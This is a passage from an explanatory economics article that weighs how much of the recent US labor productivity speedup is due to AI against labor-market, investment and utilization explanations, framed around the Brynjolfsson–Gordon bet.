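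Only very large revisions could erase Brynjolfsson's lead by themselves. Productivity is 2.8 percent above where steady annual growth of 1.8 percent since late 2019 would have put it, or 3.7 percent above if the count starts in early 2020. BLS raised the index for the third quarter of 2025 by 1.3 percent, which is less than half the smaller lead.

A smaller revision could still decide the bet if growth also slowed. If BLS lowered the current index by 1.3 percent relative to late 2019, the growth rate Brynjolfsson needs over the rest of the bet would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 percent a year. Gordon would then win if growth returned to its 2010s rate.

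## How much of the productivity growth is due to AI?

AI probably accounts for a small part of the extra productivity growth since 2019, although its share may be rising. In 2026, several economists gave more weight to investment, more intensive use of existing workers and equipment, and changes in the labor market after the pandemic.

### How much is there to explain?

If productivity had kept growing at 1.5 percent a year, its rate from late 2007 to late 2019, the index would have reached 116.2 in the third quarter of 2026. It actually reached 121.9:

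121.9 ÷ (105.102 × 1.015^6.75) ≈ 1.049

Productivity is therefore about 4.9 percent higher than the old trend would have made it.

At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, productivity was roughly on the 1.5 percent path, so the gap opened while generative AI was available. But at least 1.1 points of the gap, more than a fifth, had opened by the third quarter of 2023, when few businesses had had time to adopt the technology.

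Chad Syverson, who developed the productivity J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, dates the speedup to mid-2022. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, he argues that AI was probably not the only initial cause, because AI investment was still small relative to the economy. People were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates, which can raise productivity by moving labor to better-run firms. Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the causes of the pickup mostly predate generative AI.

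### The case for AI

Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's benefits had become visible (summarized in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent. More output from few additional workers implied higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025. He wrote that the economy was "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase", the upward part of the J-curve. He cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

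The official figures were lower. In March, BLS put 2025 productivity growth at 2.1 percent, as FloorDaily reported, and it has since raised the figure to 2.3 percent. The Economist had estimated 1.9 percent in an article that The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The Economist also said that output had grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so the gap Brynjolfsson relied on was not unusual.

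The timing also doesn't fit very well with a harvest phase that began in 2025. Productivity grew faster in 2024, at 3.2 percent, when firms should still have been in the investment phase.

Rock's explanation avoids this problem. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, he thinks the gains so far come from the machine learning of the 2010s, which firms use for tasks such as prediction, and that generative AI is too new to have affected national figures. Firms would have had about a decade to reorganize around the older technology. His view is plausible, but it needs evidence that machine learning began to raise productivity in many industries at about the same time. Like Brynjolfsson, Rock co-founded Workhelix and has a commercial interest in businesses adopting AI.

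Better evidence comes from the industries that use AI most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector, which includes software and media companies, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, attributed a similar pattern in information and communication technology to AI, because output there rose while employment fell. Hulten's theorem implies, however, that a rise of five percentage points in the productivity growth of a sector producing 7 percent of output would raise national productivity growth by only about 0.35 points.

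AI can also raise output without making its users more productive. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI infrastructure may have driven much of the GDP growth that Brynjolfsson cites. Building a data center adds to GDP before anyone uses it. But construction also takes hours of work, so the spending raises output per hour only if it shifts activity toward more productive industries or makes fuller use of existing capacity.

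### Layoffs, rehiring and surplus workers

Gordon has his own explanation for swings in productivity, based on a study of US data from 1950 to 2022 that he conducted with Hassan Sayed. When demand changes, firms adjust workers' hours only partly and after a delay, so productivity jumps when output recovers and slows down as firms catch up on hiring. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* summarizes their findings.

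The 2008–09 recession was different because firms panicked and cut too many jobs. Productivity grew by 3.2 percent a year in 2008–09, but Gordon and Sayed calculate that it would have fallen by 0.8 percent a year without the excess layoffs. Firms then spent much of the 2010s rehiring, so productivity grew by only 0.9 percent a year from 2010 to 2016 instead of 1.7 percent.

This finding leaves less growth to attribute to AI, because the 2010s rate of 1.1 percent, Gordon's benchmark for the bet, was low partly because of the recession's lingering effects. If the underlying rate was 1.7 percent, productivity is now only about 3.5 percent above trend, compared with 7.7 percent above a trend of 1.1 percent.

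Gordon and Sayed applied the same reasoning to the pandemic. From 2020 to early 2022, productivity rose by 3.3 percent a year in industries where people could work from home and fell by 2.6 percent a year in services that require personal contact. Some of the gain in the first group may not be real, because people worked unrecorded hours in the time they had once spent commuting. Gordon and Sayed expected several more years of rapid rehiring, which would have held productivity growth down. But businesses added few hours of work in 2023 and none in 2024, and productivity grew quickly. Their reasoning explains the early 2020s well but doesn't by itself explain the growth since then.

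Layoffs raise output per hour, as Gordon remarked in 2026, but total hours have grown slightly since 2024, so slow hiring has mattered more than mass layoffs. His work with Sayed suggests that some of the gain from a smaller workforce disappears when firms start hiring again.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a different labor-market explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly. In his account, they began reducing this surplus in 2022, which raised output per hour without any new technology.

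Luck compared industries to test his explanation against the AI explanation. Growth in hours worked later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted that slowdown, and none predicted which industries' productivity growth sped up through 2024. One of the measures used about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models.

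These results are evidence against a large AI effect by 2024, but they don't explain all of the gap. Shedding surplus workers returns productivity to where it would have been without them. Productivity was already on its old 1.5 percent path at the end of 2022. If surplus workers were holding it down then, the underlying trend must have been faster than 1.5 percent, and something else must explain the faster trend.

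### More capital, used harder

The Bureau of Labor Statistics last broke down the sources of labor productivity growth in March 2026, before the later revisions.

| Percentage points a year | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Labor composition | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

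TFP accounts for about 0.4 points of the speedup since 2019 and capital deepening for about 0.2, with the rest due to rounding. AI could contribute to TFP through better ways of working and to capital deepening through new servers.

The servers had made little difference by 2024, the latest year with detailed figures. Computers and other information-processing equipment added only 0.1 points to productivity growth that year, less than their average of 0.2 points in 2007–19. Research and development added 0.3 points, up from 0.1. Other intellectual property, mainly software, added 0.4 points, up from 0.2. Some of that software presumably used AI, but the figures don't separate it from the rest.

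Productivity also rises when firms work their existing staff and machines harder, which economists call higher utilization. A restaurant with the same cooks and kitchen serves more meals per hour of work on a busy night than on a quiet one. Business productivity grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5 percent in 2005–2022, according to the International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), which cites a San Francisco Fed analysis by Li (2026), *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*. Investment and higher utilization together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. They explain roughly 0.6 points of the one-point speedup, leaving about 0.4 for everything else.

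The San Francisco Fed also publishes a quarterly TFP series that removes the estimated effect of utilization. In the August 10, 2026 version, TFP rose by 1.1 percent in the four quarters to mid-2026, but utilization-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 percent. Businesses' technology probably did not get worse during that year, so the fall may be measurement error or may reflect work on adopting AI that official output figures miss. BLS has since raised its estimates of productivity growth in early 2026, so later versions of the series may show higher growth.

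Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies technology and work, cites an earlier version of the series in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He says that labor productivity grew by just 0.2 percent over a year after the Fed adjusted for people and machines being worked harder. But the Fed's adjusted series measures TFP, which also leaves out growth from capital deepening and improvements in workers' skills. Frey's figure is therefore evidence that technology contributed little that year, but not that labor productivity, the subject of the bet, would have grown by only 0.2 percent at normal utilization.

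### Estimates of AI's contribution

Two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, forecast AI's effect on TFP with the same formula:

TFP gain = (share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect) × (share of those tasks where using AI is profitable) × (average cost saving) × (labor's share of the value produced)

The last term is there because the cost saving applies to labor, which is only part of the cost of production. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two papers' assumptions.

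| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of them where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066. Aghion and Bunel's is ten times as large, mainly because they assume that AI can affect three times as many tasks and is profitable in twice the share of those tasks. The size of the cost saving, which experiments such as the call-center study measure, explains less of the difference.

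These forecasts need two adjustments before they can be compared with the 4.9 percent gap. The first is to convert TFP gains into labor productivity gains. Better technology usually leads firms to invest more, and in a standard growth model labor productivity eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by labor's share of costs. With a share of 0.6, the ten-year gains become about 1.1 percent on Acemoglu's assumptions and 11.4 percent on Aghion and Bunel's. The second is to count only the gains so far. If they began in late 2022 and accumulated evenly, AI would have raised labor productivity by 0.4 percent on Acemoglu's assumptions, less than a tenth of the gap, and by 4.3 percent on Aghion and Bunel's, nearly nine-tenths of it. Both estimates are probably too high for 2026, because firms adopted AI slowly at first and investment takes time to follow.

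In 2026, Korinek and colleagues applied a similar formula to three scenarios covering the six years to 2030. TFP rises by 0.7 percent in the modest scenario, 3.1 percent in the substantial one and 13.4 percent in the extreme one, according to the MIT Stone Center. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and firms use it in 60 percent of the cases where it could help.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave one of the lower estimates. In July 2026 he estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, about a tenth of the gap, according to Feng Difan's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But he thought productivity growth could rise in the future from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year.

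In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues also expect a noteworthy gain but consider a wide range of sizes and dates plausible. They point out that the boost from older machine learning may be fading. If Rock is right that machine learning caused the recent growth, generative AI will have to replace that contribution before it can speed up growth further.

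### Do enough businesses use AI?

About 17 percent of US firms used AI in March 2026, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Baily, Byrne and colleagues. By December the share was about a quarter, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share was 88 percent in McKinsey's late-2025 survey, but that survey relied heavily on large corporations, while the Census Bureau surveys a representative sample. Large firms employ more people, so the share of workers at companies that use AI is higher than the share of companies that use it.

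Many of those workers use it only occasionally. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of employees surveyed in the third quarter said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. If daily users became 15 percent more productive, like the call-center agents in Brynjolfsson's study, and other workers gained nothing, national productivity would rise by about 2.4 percent (0.16 × 0.15). To explain the whole 4.9 percent gap, daily users would have to become about 30 percent more productive.

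Even the 2.4 percent figure is probably too high. The call-center assistant could help with almost everything the agents did, while a daily user elsewhere may need AI for only one task in ten. Furman thinks perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to get large gains. Most have not used AI at scale, and some have become less productive because their staff spend time experimenting with it. But daily users may earn more than average, which would increase their weight in the national figure.

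Frey adds that people must spend time checking AI's work, which he calls the "verification tax". A lawyer who drafts a motion in ten minutes but spends two hours checking its citations may save little time. He cites a trial in which experienced software developers took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much better tools of late 2026. His argument still applies where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

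AI use was therefore widespread enough by 2026 to visibly affect national productivity, but probably too limited in 2023 and 2024 to have caused most of the speedup in those years. Productivity is 2.8 percent above the path the bet requires, so subtracting a 2.4 percent contribution from AI would still leave Brynjolfsson slightly ahead.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If AI is responsible, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared each sector's rate of AI adoption with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Sectors with higher adoption tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with low adoption and a large improvement. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson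 warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit. Industry data for 2025 and 2026 would allow a better test than Luck's, whose data ended in 2024, before many firms used AI heavily.

A recovery in hiring would also help show how much of the growth is due to AI. If firms have been running short of staff, productivity growth should slow as they hire, but if AI has made each hour of work more productive, they could add workers and keep most of the gain. Luck notes that in the technology boom of 1995–2000, output growth rose from a norm of 3 percent a year to about 5 percent, and productivity growth also increased. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, by contrast, productivity rose because firms cut hours.

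He thinks the current period looks more like 2009, because output has grown at about its 2013–19 pace while hours have slowed. But the comparison depends on the baseline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts output growth at 2.7 percent a year in 2019–25, up from 2.1 percent in 2007–19. Several years of faster output growth, with hours rising and utilization steady, would be much stronger evidence that AI is raising productivity than another year of strong productivity growth with little hiring.

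The most direct evidence would come from comparing similar firms that adopt AI at different times, as Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did with call-center agents. Researchers would need to follow the firms for years and count the hours staff spend on training and redesigning their work. Otherwise, the J-curve could make successful adopters look unproductive at first.
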